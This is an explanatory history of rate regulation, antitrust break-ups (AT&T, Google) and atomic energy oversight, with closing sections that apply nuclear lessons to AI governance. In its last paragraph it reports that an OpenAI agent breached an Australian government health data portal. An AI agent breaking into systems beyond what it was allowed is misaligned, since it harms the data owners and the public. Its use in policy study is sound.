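### From Smyth v. Ames to Hope Natural Gas

The courts soon limited voters' control over prices. In 1890 the Supreme Court held that a railroad must be able to challenge a rate before a judge. In 1893 Nebraska passed a law that cut rail freight rates within the state by an average of 29.5 per cent, and railroad investors sued.

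In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down these rates because they would have left most of the railroads with a loss on that freight. The Burlington railroad's figures show how much this calculation depended on estimates. For every $100 of its old revenue, the new law would have left it $70.50. Its operating expenses on all its Nebraska business were $66.24 per $100, but a state official had estimated that local freight cost at least $10 more. The Burlington would have lost $5.74 with the extra $10 included, but would have had $4.26 left for interest and profit without it.

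The Court ruled that a regulated company had a right to a fair return on the "fair value" of its property. It listed factors for judges to consider, including the property's original cost, the current cost of building it, the market value of the company's shares and bonds, and its probable earnings, but did not explain how much weight to give each. The ruling also gave customers some protection, since a railroad could not raise its rates to pay dividends on shares with no real investment behind them.

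Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote in his opinion that expert commissions would set rates better than legislatures, and the Federal Judicial Center notes that many states then created such commissions. But judges kept final authority over rates. Gordon, in *Smyth v. Ames 169 U.S. 466 (1898)*, criticises the Court for taking on technical work that belonged to experts. The Court continued to do this work for about forty years.

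Part of the fair-value rule was circular. Suppose a company earns $16 million a year and investors expect an 8 per cent return, so they value it at $200 million. If the regulator halves its profit, investors will value it at $100 million. The remaining $8 million is then 8 per cent of the company's value, so the cut looks fair. The same reasoning would justify doubling the profit.

Valuing the property at the cost of rebuilding it avoided this circular reasoning, but engineers argued at length about something nobody intended to build. The method also made the valuation depend on inflation. In the 1890s, after a long fall in prices, critics of the railroads liked it because it produced low values. After the First World War, when prices had risen sharply, the companies preferred it. Justice Louis Brandeis argued in 1923 that regulators should instead use the amount investors had prudently put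 in, which was recorded in the company's accounts.

The Court finally gave up the fair-value rule in a case about natural gas prices. Standard Oil of New Jersey, the largest company left after the break-up of 1911, owned both Hope Natural Gas in West Virginia and Hope's biggest customer, East Ohio Gas. In 1938, Cleveland and Akron complained that Hope was overcharging East Ohio, which passed the cost on to their residents.

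Hope estimated that its property would cost $97 million to rebuild and, after allowing for wear, claimed a rate base of $66 million. The Federal Power Commission ignored the rebuilding cost and started with the $51.96 million it found the property had actually cost. It subtracted $22.33 million for worn equipment and used-up gas, then added $4.08 million for working capital, future investment and unused gas land, which gave a rate base of $33.71 million. At a 6.5 per cent return, Hope could earn $2.19 million a year, compared with at least $5.8 million before.

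Much of the gap came from costs that Hope's customers had already paid. Before 1923, for example, Hope had treated about $12.6 million spent on drilling wells as a running cost and recovered it through its prices. It now wanted to add the wells to its rate base and earn a return on them. Hope's behaviour also cast doubt on its $66 million figure. Based on that figure, it had earned only 3.27 per cent a year from 1937 to 1940, yet it had not asked for higher prices.

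In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Commission's order. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that fair value was the "end product" of setting rates and could not be the starting point. From then on, judges would review the result of an order, not the method behind it. A company had to be able to pay its costs, attract capital and offer investors about what they could earn elsewhere at similar risk. Challengers had to show convincingly that an order's effects were unreasonable.

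West Virginia complained that cheaper gas for Ohio would reduce its own tax revenue and the value of its gas fields. The Court replied that Congress had passed the law mainly to protect consumers, and that the state's indirect losses could not justify charging consumers high prices.

The decision freed regulators from the fair-value rule, but they still had to find out what the company spent, whether its payments to sister companies were reasonable, who had paid for its equipment, how long that equipment would last and how much customers would buy. State commissions had failed at this because they could rarely discover what it cost a pipeline company to bring gas from another state. The Natural Gas Act of 1938 therefore let the federal commission inspect companies' books, demand reports and control how they calculated depreciation.

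Hope was fairly easy to measure because it sold one product by volume, and its geologists and the Commission's differed by only about 1 per cent on how much gas remained. Even so, after the cities complained, the Commission took almost four years to order lower prices. It estimated that Hope had overcharged East Ohio by $3.2 million in 1940 alone, but it had no power to order a refund. The order was still useful when it came, because Hope was selling the same gas through much the same pipes.

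## What regulation and break-up achieved, from 1944

The *Hope* decision let American regulators set prices without first estimating what a company's property would cost to rebuild. Most economists assumed that regulation saved electricity and telephone customers a great deal of money, but nobody measured whether it did until 1962.

### Electricity prices with and without a commission

Stigler and Friedland's *What Can Regulators Regulate?* (1962) compared electricity prices across American states in the early 1920s. About a third of the states had not started regulating electricity by 1920, so they served as a comparison group. After allowing for differences in income, city population, fuel prices and the share of power from cheap hydropower, Stigler and Friedland found that prices in the regulated states were less than 5 per cent lower, a gap small enough to have arisen by chance. They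 concluded that a commission had little room to change prices, because a company would lose customers if it charged too much and investors if it charged too little.

But Stigler and Friedland had coded the regulated states wrongly and used the wrong kind of logarithm. Sam Peltzman, a fellow Chicago economist, repeated the calculation on the original data and described the result in Chicago Booth Review (1993). With both errors corrected, regulation appears to have lowered prices by about a quarter and raised electricity sales by more than half. The corrected estimate is still not statistically significant, so it does not prove that regulation worked. But the data never supported the study's best-known claim, that regulation made almost no difference.

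Comparing states at one moment is also weak evidence because each state chose whether to regulate. The economist Gregg Jarrell found in 1978 that the states that regulated earliest had unusually low electricity prices beforehand, and that prices and profits then rose, as one would expect if the companies wanted commissions to shield them from competition, as Samuel Insull had. Upadhyaya and Mixon (1995), in *Regulatory capture and the price of electricity*, followed prices over time and found that regulators tended to step in when prices, and therefore profits, were falling. Later research, described in Knowledge Problem's *Continuing Debate over the Economic Origins of Electric Utility Regulation*, examined whether state commissions at least encouraged investment by protecting companies from arbitrary treatment. It concluded that the commissions' vulnerability to capture outweighed any such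 protection. The sceptics have the stronger case on early electricity regulation, but because of this later work rather than the study that made them famous.

### Why regulated companies built too much

The rate formula, which gives a company a percentage return on its rate base, also had a flaw. In *Behavior of the Firm Under Regulatory Constraint*, Averch and Johnson (1962) showed that a company will use too much capital if its regulator allows a higher return than investors require. If the regulator allows 8 per cent and investors require only 6, each extra $100 million of rate base brings the owners $2 million a year more than they require.

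Suppose the company must meet growing demand. It can buy electricity from a neighbour for $5 million a year, or build a power station for $100 million. Leaving out fuel and depreciation, the station costs $6 million a year to finance, so buying is cheaper. But the company makes a profit on a station it owns, and only recovers its costs on electricity it buys. So it builds the station, and customers pay $8 million a year instead of $5 million.

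In Averch and Johnson's model, the company behaves as if capital cost it less than it really does:

Apparent cost of capital = r − [λ / (1 − λ)] × (s − r)

Here r is the true cost of capital, s is the allowed return, and λ is the extra profit the company would make if the regulator let it earn one more dollar. If λ is 0.5 in the example, the company treats capital as costing 4 per cent, so the station seems to cost $4 million a year, less than the $5 million for bought electricity.

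A regulator could remove the temptation by allowing a return of exactly 6 per cent, but the owners would then gain nothing from choosing the cheaper option either. At 5 per cent they would refuse to invest at all. Nobody can observe precisely what return investors require, so regulators tend to allow too much rather than risk allowing too little.

Averch and Johnson applied their model to telephone and telegraph companies. It also explains why a monopoly might enter a market where it loses money. Suppose the company in the example spends $100 million on equipment for a competitive business that returns only $5 million a year. The regulator lets it earn $8 million more in total profit, so it can collect the other $3 million by raising prices for its captive customers. The owners are $2 million better off, and a more efficient rival may go bankrupt.

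*A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism* (1987), a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, lists four studies from the 1970s that found electricity companies using too much capital. Other studies from those years did not find this. One reason may be that commissions rarely enforced the allowed return continuously. The economist Paul Joskow argued in 1974 that they mostly left a company alone until it asked to raise its prices. While costs were falling, as they did for electricity in the 1950s and 1960s, a company could go years without a review and keep whatever it saved, so it had good reason not to waste money.

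### Capture

In 1971 Stigler published a theory of why regulation so often seemed to help the companies it was meant to restrain. As Peltzman explains it, regulation works like a market. Politicians and regulators can raise prices or keep out new competitors, and an industry and its customers both bid for decisions that favour them, using votes, campaign contributions and jobs for officials who leave government.

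The industry usually wins the bidding because it is better organised. If a rule costs each of 5 million households $10 a year and gives the money to five companies, each company gains $10 million a year and can pay lawyers to defend the rule full-time. A household that spent even one afternoon studying the rule would lose more than it could save, and it would benefit from a repeal whether or not it had helped.

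The theory fit the evidence economists had been collecting. William Jordan reviewed that evidence in 1972 and found that regulation made little difference to monopolies but raised prices in industries that would otherwise have been competitive, especially transport. Airlines became the standard example. The Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes between American states from 1938, and in forty years it admitted no new major airline. Flights within California, which the Board did not control, cost roughly half as much as similar flights elsewhere.

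Stigler's own evidence was thinner. He showed, for instance, that states' weight limits for trucks varied with how much their farmers had invested in trucks. Those farmers may have lobbied for higher limits, but heavier trucks may also have been more useful to everyone in a farming state. In a reassessment of Stigler's article, Carrigan and Coglianese point out that his evidence could not rule out the theory he was attacking, that regulators serve the public. Peltzman and Gary Becker later extended Stigler's theory to regulators who balance several groups, and Stigler came to accept this.

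Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), complain that people allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. They ask for evidence that a policy moved away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended this and brought it about. They also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where regulation still does more good than harm. Only strong capture justifies abolishing a regulator. For weak capture, they favour remedies such as paying an advocate to argue for consumers before the regulator, and drawing on experts who do not depend on the industry.

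The history of airline regulation supports Carpenter and Moss as well as Stigler. If any American regulator was strongly captured, the Civil Aeronautics Board was. Yet in 1978 Congress ended the Board's control of fares and routes. Most large airlines opposed the change, while the Board's own chairman, Alfred Kahn, supported it. This is hard to explain with a theory in which organised producers always win.

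### Bidding for a monopoly and capping its price

Harold Demsetz proposed in 1968 that governments stop regulating natural monopolies and auction them instead. Companies would bid for the right to serve a town, and the one that offered customers the lowest price would win. In the town whose water cost $150 per household to supply, competing bidders would push the price down towards $150, and no official would have to inspect their accounts.

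Problems with auctions arise after the winner is chosen. In 1970 Oakland, California, gave its cable television franchise to a company that had offered a very low price. The company fell behind schedule and overspent, then asked for easier terms. The economist Oliver Williamson recounted in 1976 that the city agreed because starting again would have delayed the service further and meant going to court. Renewal is also difficult because the existing company owns the pipes or cables. A new winner has to buy them, and someone must decide what they are worth, which brings back the argument over fair value. Auctions work best where the equipment is easy to move or the government owns it, as with bus routes and rubbish collection.

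Britain tried a different approach when it sold British Telecom to investors in 1984. The economist Stephen Littlechild had advised the government to cap prices and leave profits alone:

Permitted price change = inflation − X

For British Telecom, X began at 3 per cent, so if inflation was 5 per cent, its average price for the capped services could rise by 2 per cent. A company that cut its costs faster than the cap required kept the difference until the next review, usually about five years later. Until then, it could not charge more by building more than it needed.

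Price caps gave companies a strong reason to cut costs, but some of them saved money by letting service get worse, so regulators had to add quality standards. To set a cap, regulators also had to forecast the company's costs and decide what its investors should earn, so each review brought back much of the work of rate regulation.

Regulators then found it hard to let companies keep large savings. In August 1994 Littlechild, by then the electricity regulator, announced new caps for local electricity companies. That winter Northern Electric, one of these companies, fought off a takeover by promising its shareholders about £5 a share, which suggested that the caps were far too loose. Littlechild reopened his decision and tightened the caps. In 1997 a new government took £5.2 billion from the privatised utilities in a special tax. Customers had good reason to be angry, but a company that expects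 to lose its savings has less incentive to cut costs.

### The patents AT&T opened in 1956

AT&T faced rate regulation, conduct rules and finally a break-up. In 1956 it controlled 98 per cent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 per cent of its local ones. Its local companies bought their equipment from an AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric, which made more than 90 per cent of American telephone equipment. Bell Laboratories did the research, and the whole group was known as the Bell System. State commissions had the same trouble judging Western Electric's prices as they had judging the holding companies' fees.

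The Justice Department sued in January 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Defense Department intervened because it relied on Bell Labs for weapons research. The suit stopped in 1952 on the ground that the Korean War effort needed AT&T. The next administration's attorney general asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury", and AT&T offered to license its patents.

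The consent decree of January 1956 followed that offer closely. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to almost anyone who asked and stay out of every business except telecommunications. In 1959 a House subcommittee called the decree "devoid of merit" as an antitrust measure. The American government had found it hard to act against a company it depended on for defence, as had the British ministers who needed the East India Company's army.

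Watzinger and colleagues tested how the free patents affected other inventors. A new patent must cite the earlier ones it builds on, even if those are free to use, so citations give a rough count of the inventions that followed from each patent. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before the suit with 70,180 patents from other owners that came from the same years and fields and had received the same number of citations before 1949. The two groups received citations at almost the same rate until 1954. Bell's patents began to receive more in 1955, when companies could already expect the decree, and over about five years they received 17 per cent more. Citations from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32 per cent, and those from large, established companies by only about 6 per cent.

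None of the increase came in telecommunications equipment, the market the suit was about. About 42 per cent of the patents were in that field, but a company that used them to design a better telephone had no one to sell it to, because AT&T's local companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones to their lines. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020), the journal version of the economists' paper, reached the same conclusion.

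Citations are a noisy measure, partly because patent examiners add some of them, but noise is unlikely to explain the contrast between the fields. People in the industry also noticed the effect. Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, credited the suit with letting independent companies get started in semiconductors.

### The break-up of 1984

The Federal Communications Commission repeatedly tried to open the telephone business to competition with rules about conduct. In 1968 it ordered AT&T to let customers attach other companies' devices. AT&T then required those customers to rent a protective connector from it, and the argument over whether the network needed one lasted most of the next decade. The Commission knew far less than AT&T's engineers about what might damage the network, so it could not easily tell a technical objection from an excuse.

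In November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again, accusing it of refusing to connect rival long-distance companies and rival equipment to its local networks, and of steering its local companies' orders to Western Electric. The trial began in 1981. The Defense Department again wanted a settlement, as did others in the Reagan administration, but William Baxter, the official in charge of the case, refused to give way. He thought regulation itself gave AT&T a motive to exclude rivals. Commissions limited its profits on local calls, so it used its control of local lines to earn more elsewhere.

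AT&T settled in January 1982. On 1 January 1984 it gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional firms known as the Baby Bells. These had to give every long-distance company equal access to their lines, and they could not manufacture equipment. AT&T kept long-distance service, Western Electric and most of Bell Labs. This structural separation removed the conflict of interest that earlier rules were meant to control. The former Bell companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58 per cent in 1986.

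Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, measured the effect on inventions. They compared 232 narrow fields of technology, in which Bell had received at least five patents in the ten years before the suit, with 6,144 neighbouring fields in which it had not. American inventors' patents in the two groups had followed similar trends through the 1970s. After the settlement, patents in Bell's fields rose by 19 per cent relative to the others, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 per cent. That amounts to about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6 per cent of all those granted to American inventors. Companies that already held patents produced 63 per cent of the increase, which suggests that many capable rivals had been waiting for a chance to enter Bell's fields.

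An invention can be patented without being useful. Watzinger and Schnitzer partly address this by showing that spending on telecommunications research also jumped and that the average quality of patents did not fall. They found a similar rise of 15 per cent in oil technology after the break-up of Standard Oil. Two break-ups are still a small sample, and the 1980s also brought cheap microprocessors and optical fibre. Comparing neighbouring fields removes some of their influence but probably not all of it.

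### What the monopoly did well

The best argument for leaving AT&T alone was Bell Labs. Its researchers invented the transistor, the solar cell and the Unix operating system, and founded information theory. In 1950 it employed 6,000 people, a third of them professional scientists and engineers. A company facing competitors could hardly have afforded so much research with no obvious product, because rivals would have copied much of what it discovered. AT&T's regulators let it pay for the work out of telephone bills. AT&T also charged more for long-distance calls to keep local service cheap, and the share of American homes with a telephone rose from 37 per cent in 1940 to 93 per cent in 1980.

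Inventors who used Bell's patents gained from the 1956 decree, but those patents existed because a monopoly had paid for the research. For industries outside telecommunications, a rich, regulated laboratory that had to share its discoveries may have been better than either a secretive monopoly or a dozen smaller laboratories.

AT&T sometimes withheld its own inventions. A Bell Labs engineer built an answering machine in 1934, but managers kept it secret because they feared people would make fewer calls if their conversations could be recorded.

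Many people expected the break-up to ruin Bell Labs. To estimate what would have happened without it, Watzinger and Schnitzer combined the patent records of IBM, Kodak and General Electric into an imaginary company whose patenting had matched Bell's before 1982. The Bell companies filed 107 fewer patents a year than this benchmark, a fall of 24 per cent. In a similar comparison, they filed about 16 more patents a year that ranked in the top tenth of their field by citations. The benchmark for all patents is questionable because IBM makes up almost half of it, and the government dropped its antitrust suit against IBM on the day AT&T settled. IBM may have patented more because it was free of the suit.

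Basic science continued at Bell Labs, where researchers between 1982 and 1990 did work that later won four Nobel Prizes. But the figures end in 1990, and the worst losses came later. AT&T spun off its equipment business, with most of Bell Labs, in 1996, and the new owner cut research sharply after the telecommunications crash of 2001. The break-up probably contributed to these losses, because it had taken away the captive customers who paid for the laboratory.

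ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023) argues that break-ups can be so costly that governments should use them only if nothing milder will work. AT&T nearly meets that test, because regulators had tried milder measures for decades.

### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

The settlement opened long-distance calling and equipment to competition but left each Baby Bell with a local monopoly. In the Telecommunications Act of 1996, Congress tried to open the local market too. The Baby Bells had to lease parts of their networks to competitors at prices based on cost. In return, each could sell long-distance service in its own region once regulators agreed that its local network was open.

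Regulators now had to decide what "cost" meant. The Federal Communications Commission chose the cost of building an efficient modern network, and the local companies, which had spent more than that, challenged this choice in court. As in *Smyth v. Ames*, the companies wanted the valuation that favored them. The Supreme Court approved the Commission's method in 2002, six years after the act. In 2004 a lower court struck down some of the most important leasing rules, and the Commission soon abandoned them.

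AT&T and MCI, the largest long-distance companies, had relied on leased lines to offer local service. Former Baby Bells bought both within two years. By the end of 2006, three companies owned all seven Baby Bells, and one of them had taken the name AT&T. But local telephone companies eventually lost much of their power, mostly to mobile and cable companies that had their own networks and did not need to lease a rival's.

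### Google, from 2020

The Justice Department's next major monopoly case was against Google, which it sued in October 2020 for paying Apple and others to make Google their default search engine. These payments exceeded $26 billion in 2021. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly through its contracts for default placement.

In September 2025, Judge Mehta refused the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. According to Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*, he banned exclusive contracts for search and AI products and ordered Google to give competitors some of its search data, but let it keep paying for default placement. Chatbots had become popular since the government sued, and Mehta treated them as new competition that made drastic measures less necessary.

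The order took effect on 3 February 2026. In late May, MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reported that Google had not yet had to share any data. The technical committee overseeing the order had not settled the licence terms or the privacy safeguards, and nobody had decided which companies counted as competitors. Google argues that AI companies should get nothing, since their products did not exist in the period the case covered and have succeeded without its help. Koenig's *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (2026) reports that in November the committee told the judge that Google could supply AI companies with search results while preventing them from using the results to ground their models' answers. Many AI companies would want the results mainly for grounding.

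Both sides have appealed. Google says that Apple chose the better product. The government wants the court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states that joined the suit argue that unless the court bans payments for default status, Google can use the profits of its past misconduct to buy future defaults (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Perlman (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* that the appeals court will hear the case in January 2027.

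A second case, about Google's advertising technology, has had a similar outcome. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema declined to make Google sell its advertising exchange and instead imposed rules on its conduct, with six years of supervision.

| Case | Complaint | Remedy ordered or agreed | Years between | What happened next |
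|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T's patents | January 1949 | January 1956 | 7 | Free licences began at once |
| AT&T's break-up | November 1974 | January 1982 | 7 | The companies separated in January 1984, 9 years after the complaint |
| Google search | October 2020 | September 2025 | 5 | Most rules began in February 2026, but data-sharing was still waiting in May |
| Google advertising | January 2023 | September 2026 | 3½ | Six years of supervision |

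Delay did less harm in telephones than in search, because AT&T still controlled the same local wires when it was broken up in 1984 as it had when the government sued in 1974. Search changed a great deal during the Google case. The government filed its complaint two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and by the time Judge Mehta chose a remedy, he had to predict how generative AI would affect search.

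European regulators can move faster because they do not have to prove a monopoly case first. The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on large platforms in advance, including a duty on Google to share search data. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that the European Commission began specifying that duty in January 2026 and finished in July, and that its order covers AI services with a search function. The whole process took longer than six months, since the duty had applied to Google since March 2024 and the Commission found that the data Google had been offering was inadequate. Google has appealed against the order and asked the court for interim relief.

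## Atomic energy: a government monopoly and its overseers, from 1945

Regulation and break-up both leave an industry in private hands, but in 1946 Congress chose to have the government own atomic energy technology itself. The army had built the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War, so there was no private industry to regulate. Congress had to decide which part of the government should control the technology and who should oversee that part.

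### The fight over military control

In October 1945 the War Department's allies in Congress introduced a bill to put atomic energy under a part-time commission on which serving officers could sit. Scientists who broke its secrecy rules could face ten years in prison. Some leading physicists supported the bill, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. Many of their colleagues feared that wartime secrecy would become permanent. They formed what became the Federation of American Scientists and went to Washington to lobby against it. Members of Congress listened, partly because few other people understood the subject.

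Senator Brien McMahon proposed a full-time civilian commission instead. The discovery of a Soviet spy ring in Canada then helped those who wanted a role for the army, and the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 was a compromise. Five civilians ran the new Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all the country's bomb material and nearly all the plants that made it. A committee of officers could object to the Commission's decisions on military matters. If the secretary of war or of the navy took up the objection, the president decided. The scientists had won civilian control, but against their wishes, information about making bombs stayed secret unless the Commission released it.

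### A committee with every power but a reason to refuse

The Act also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, made up of nine senators and nine representatives. The Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed", whereas most committees had to ask an agency for information. The Joint Committee could also send bills to both chambers, a power that no other permanent joint committee had. Separate House and Senate committees normally examine a bill, so one may catch what the other misses, but the same 18 members examined atomic energy bills for both chambers. Later laws sent the Commission's spending plans through the Joint Committee too.

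The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could see what the Atomic Energy Commission was doing, step in early and withhold its funding. But it had little reason to do so. Several influential members came from New Mexico, Washington and Tennessee, where the Commission's laboratories and plants employed thousands of people. Secrecy kept most other members of Congress from asking informed questions.

The Committee often wanted the Commission to do more. In October 1949 the Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. McMahon, by then the Committee's chairman, urged President Truman to go ahead, and Truman did so in January 1950. McMahon may have been right, since the Soviet Union was soon developing its own. Oppenheimer's later treatment is harder to defend. In 1953 William Borden, until recently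 the Committee's staff director, told the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent, citing, among other things, his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The Commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance the next year, which gave other advisers a reason to keep their doubts to themselves.

### Why Congress split the Commission in 1974

In 1954 Congress let private companies own nuclear reactors under licence. The Commission had to help this industry grow and protect the public from it. Two years later its safety advisers doubted that a new type of reactor planned near Detroit was safe. The Commission approved construction anyway and tried to keep their report confidential. The Joint Committee's chairman protested, and in 1957 Congress made such reports public. The same law limited what the industry would have to pay after an accident. In 1966 some of the Detroit reactor's fuel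 melted, though nobody was hurt.

At hearings that began in 1972, engineers from the Commission's own laboratories questioned whether emergency cooling systems would work, and some said the Commission had suppressed their criticism. Alvin Weinberg, who lost his job as head of the Oak Ridge laboratory in 1973, later recalled that Chet Holifield, a leading member of the Joint Committee, had told him to consider leaving the field if he was worried about reactor safety.

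The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency took over research and weapons. Congress was also responding to the oil crisis and wanted a single agency for all energy research. In 1977 Congress stripped the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of its powers.

The split followed the principle that a body that promotes a technology should not judge its safety, because each danger it finds counts against its own success. The case for keeping railroads out of coal mining is similar. Japan later provided more evidence for the principle. Until 2012 its nuclear safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry blamed the 2011 Fukushima disaster partly on collusion between regulators and the industry.

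Separation did not immediately change how American regulators thought, since many of the same people moved to the new agency. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced them. More recent critics argue instead that a regulator responsible only for safety may refuse too much, because it takes the blame for accidents but gets no credit for cheap, clean electricity. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to avoid limiting the benefits of nuclear power unnecessarily. Excessive caution does real harm, but a legislature can correct it by changing the regulator's instructions, which is much easier than finding a danger that a promoter has hidden.

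### Where the division of power stopped

Congress divided the management of atomic energy but left the decision to use the bomb to one person, the president. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman had ordered the army to drop no more bombs without his approval. For a few years the civilian Commission stored the weapons, and in 1948 Truman refused to give them to the armed forces. He transferred a few in 1951, during the Korean War, and by the end of the decade the armed forces held most of the weapons.

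Today only the president can order a nuclear attack, and he needs nobody's consent, not even the defence secretary's. He chooses from prepared plans and confirms his identity with a code, and the Pentagon passes the order to the crews. Lower in the chain of command, nobody can act alone. Two officers in a missile control centre must turn their keys together, and normally a second crew has to do the same. In 1973 Harold Hering, an air force major training as a missile launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him.

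This arrangement was originally meant to keep generals from starting a nuclear war. Supporters add that Russian missiles could arrive within half an hour, which might leave the president less than ten minutes to decide. They also argue that if he needed the consent of others, an enemy might hope to win by killing them or cutting them off. Opponents reply that a decision that could kill millions of people should not depend on one person's judgement, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war.

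The argument about speed is strong when enemy missiles are in the air, but much weaker when the United States would strike first. In 2018 Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that, before a first strike, the defence secretary should confirm that the order was genuine and the attorney general that it was legal. Critics worry that this would make American promises to defend allies less believable. The president can also dismiss both officials, though they might still slow him down, and a refusal would give officers a reason to hesitate. Officers can refuse an illegal order now, but lawyers have already reviewed the prepared plans, so a crew would have little reason to doubt an order to carry one out.

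### The Baruch Plan

Congress could create and abolish the Commission, but no comparable authority stands above national governments. In March 1946 a group led by Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, soon to be the Commission's first chairman, proposed creating such an authority for atomic energy. The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspectors could not reliably police national atomic programmes, because a factory making reactor fuel could also make material for bombs. It recommended that an international body own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. If any country then opened its own mine or plant, others would know at once that it was breaking the rules.

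The report relied more on early warning than on punishment. An example with invented numbers shows how warning could deter cheating. Two states each value a world without atomic bombs at 8, a world where both have them at 4, and being the only one with them at 10. A state that cheats gets 10 if the other doesn't notice in time to build its own bombs, and 4 if it does. If the chance of being noticed in time is 20 per cent, cheating is worth 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10, or 8.8, which is more than the 8 from keeping the agreement. At 50 per cent, cheating is worth only 7, so both states do better to keep the agreement, even though no court can punish them.

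Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, added automatic punishments that no country could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the new system was working. The Soviet Union wanted every country to destroy its bombs first and discuss inspection later, and it insisted on keeping its veto. The negotiations failed, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

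*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In another, Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the plan's failure on Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics.

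The example assumes that a state that catches the other cheating can quickly build its own bombs. In 1946 only the United States knew how to build one, so early warning would have protected the Americans much better than the Soviets, which helps to explain the Soviet refusal. A fairer plan might have failed too, because Stalin already had a bomb programme and did not want foreigners inspecting his country. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the 1968 treaty limiting the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else.

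### What carries over to AI

Inspectors under that treaty can count what they are looking for. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which does the inspecting, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. It checks each store with simple arithmetic:

Missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a store of nuclear material starts the year with 500 kilograms, receives 100, ships 80 and ends with 511, inspectors will look for the missing 9 kilograms. A thief who copies an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, leaves the originals in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft.

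Chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz summarises, argue that governments can control chips because they are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain. They concede that chips are harder to detect than plutonium because they give off no radiation, and that the release of a model's weights could undermine the controls. Baker, also covered in Hatz's review, thinks that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties, but only if governments develop the methods in advance. This seems plausible for the largest training runs, which need enormous numbers of chips, but not for models that people have already copied.

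Another difference is that in 1945 the American government owned the bomb and the plants that made it, whereas AI companies own their models. Nationalising them would mean taking the technology from its owners, and would require safeguards against the officials who then ran it. Even complete government control did not keep the bomb secret for long. Hatz cites Ord, who found that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, and who expects rival AI teams to stay close behind a leader for similar reasons.

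The principle behind the 1974 split does not depend on these conditions. A government office that both promotes AI and judges its safety would have the same conflict of interest that the Atomic Energy Commission had. Several works in Hatz's review recommend an outside regulator for AI, and one proposes requiring developers to prove that their risks stay below a set limit, as nuclear operators must.

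Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it can show what will not work and make bold proposals easier to discuss. That is true, but a past failure is a warning only if its cause still applies. The Baruch Plan is a warning for AI only if a country that is behind would again refuse to stay behind. China probably would refuse, because an American proposal to freeze AI development today would leave the United States ahead, much as Baruch's plan would have.

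Hendrycks and colleagues, also in the review, suggest that states could do without an agreement and instead deter one another from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage each other's data centres. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is hard to hide, but a state might not notice a rival's breakthrough in AI, or might attack because it wrongly believed there had been one.

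### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, they agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, according to *Urgent* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua.

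In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that the channel would first require each government to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thinks one likely reason to use the channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Australia has already said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals.

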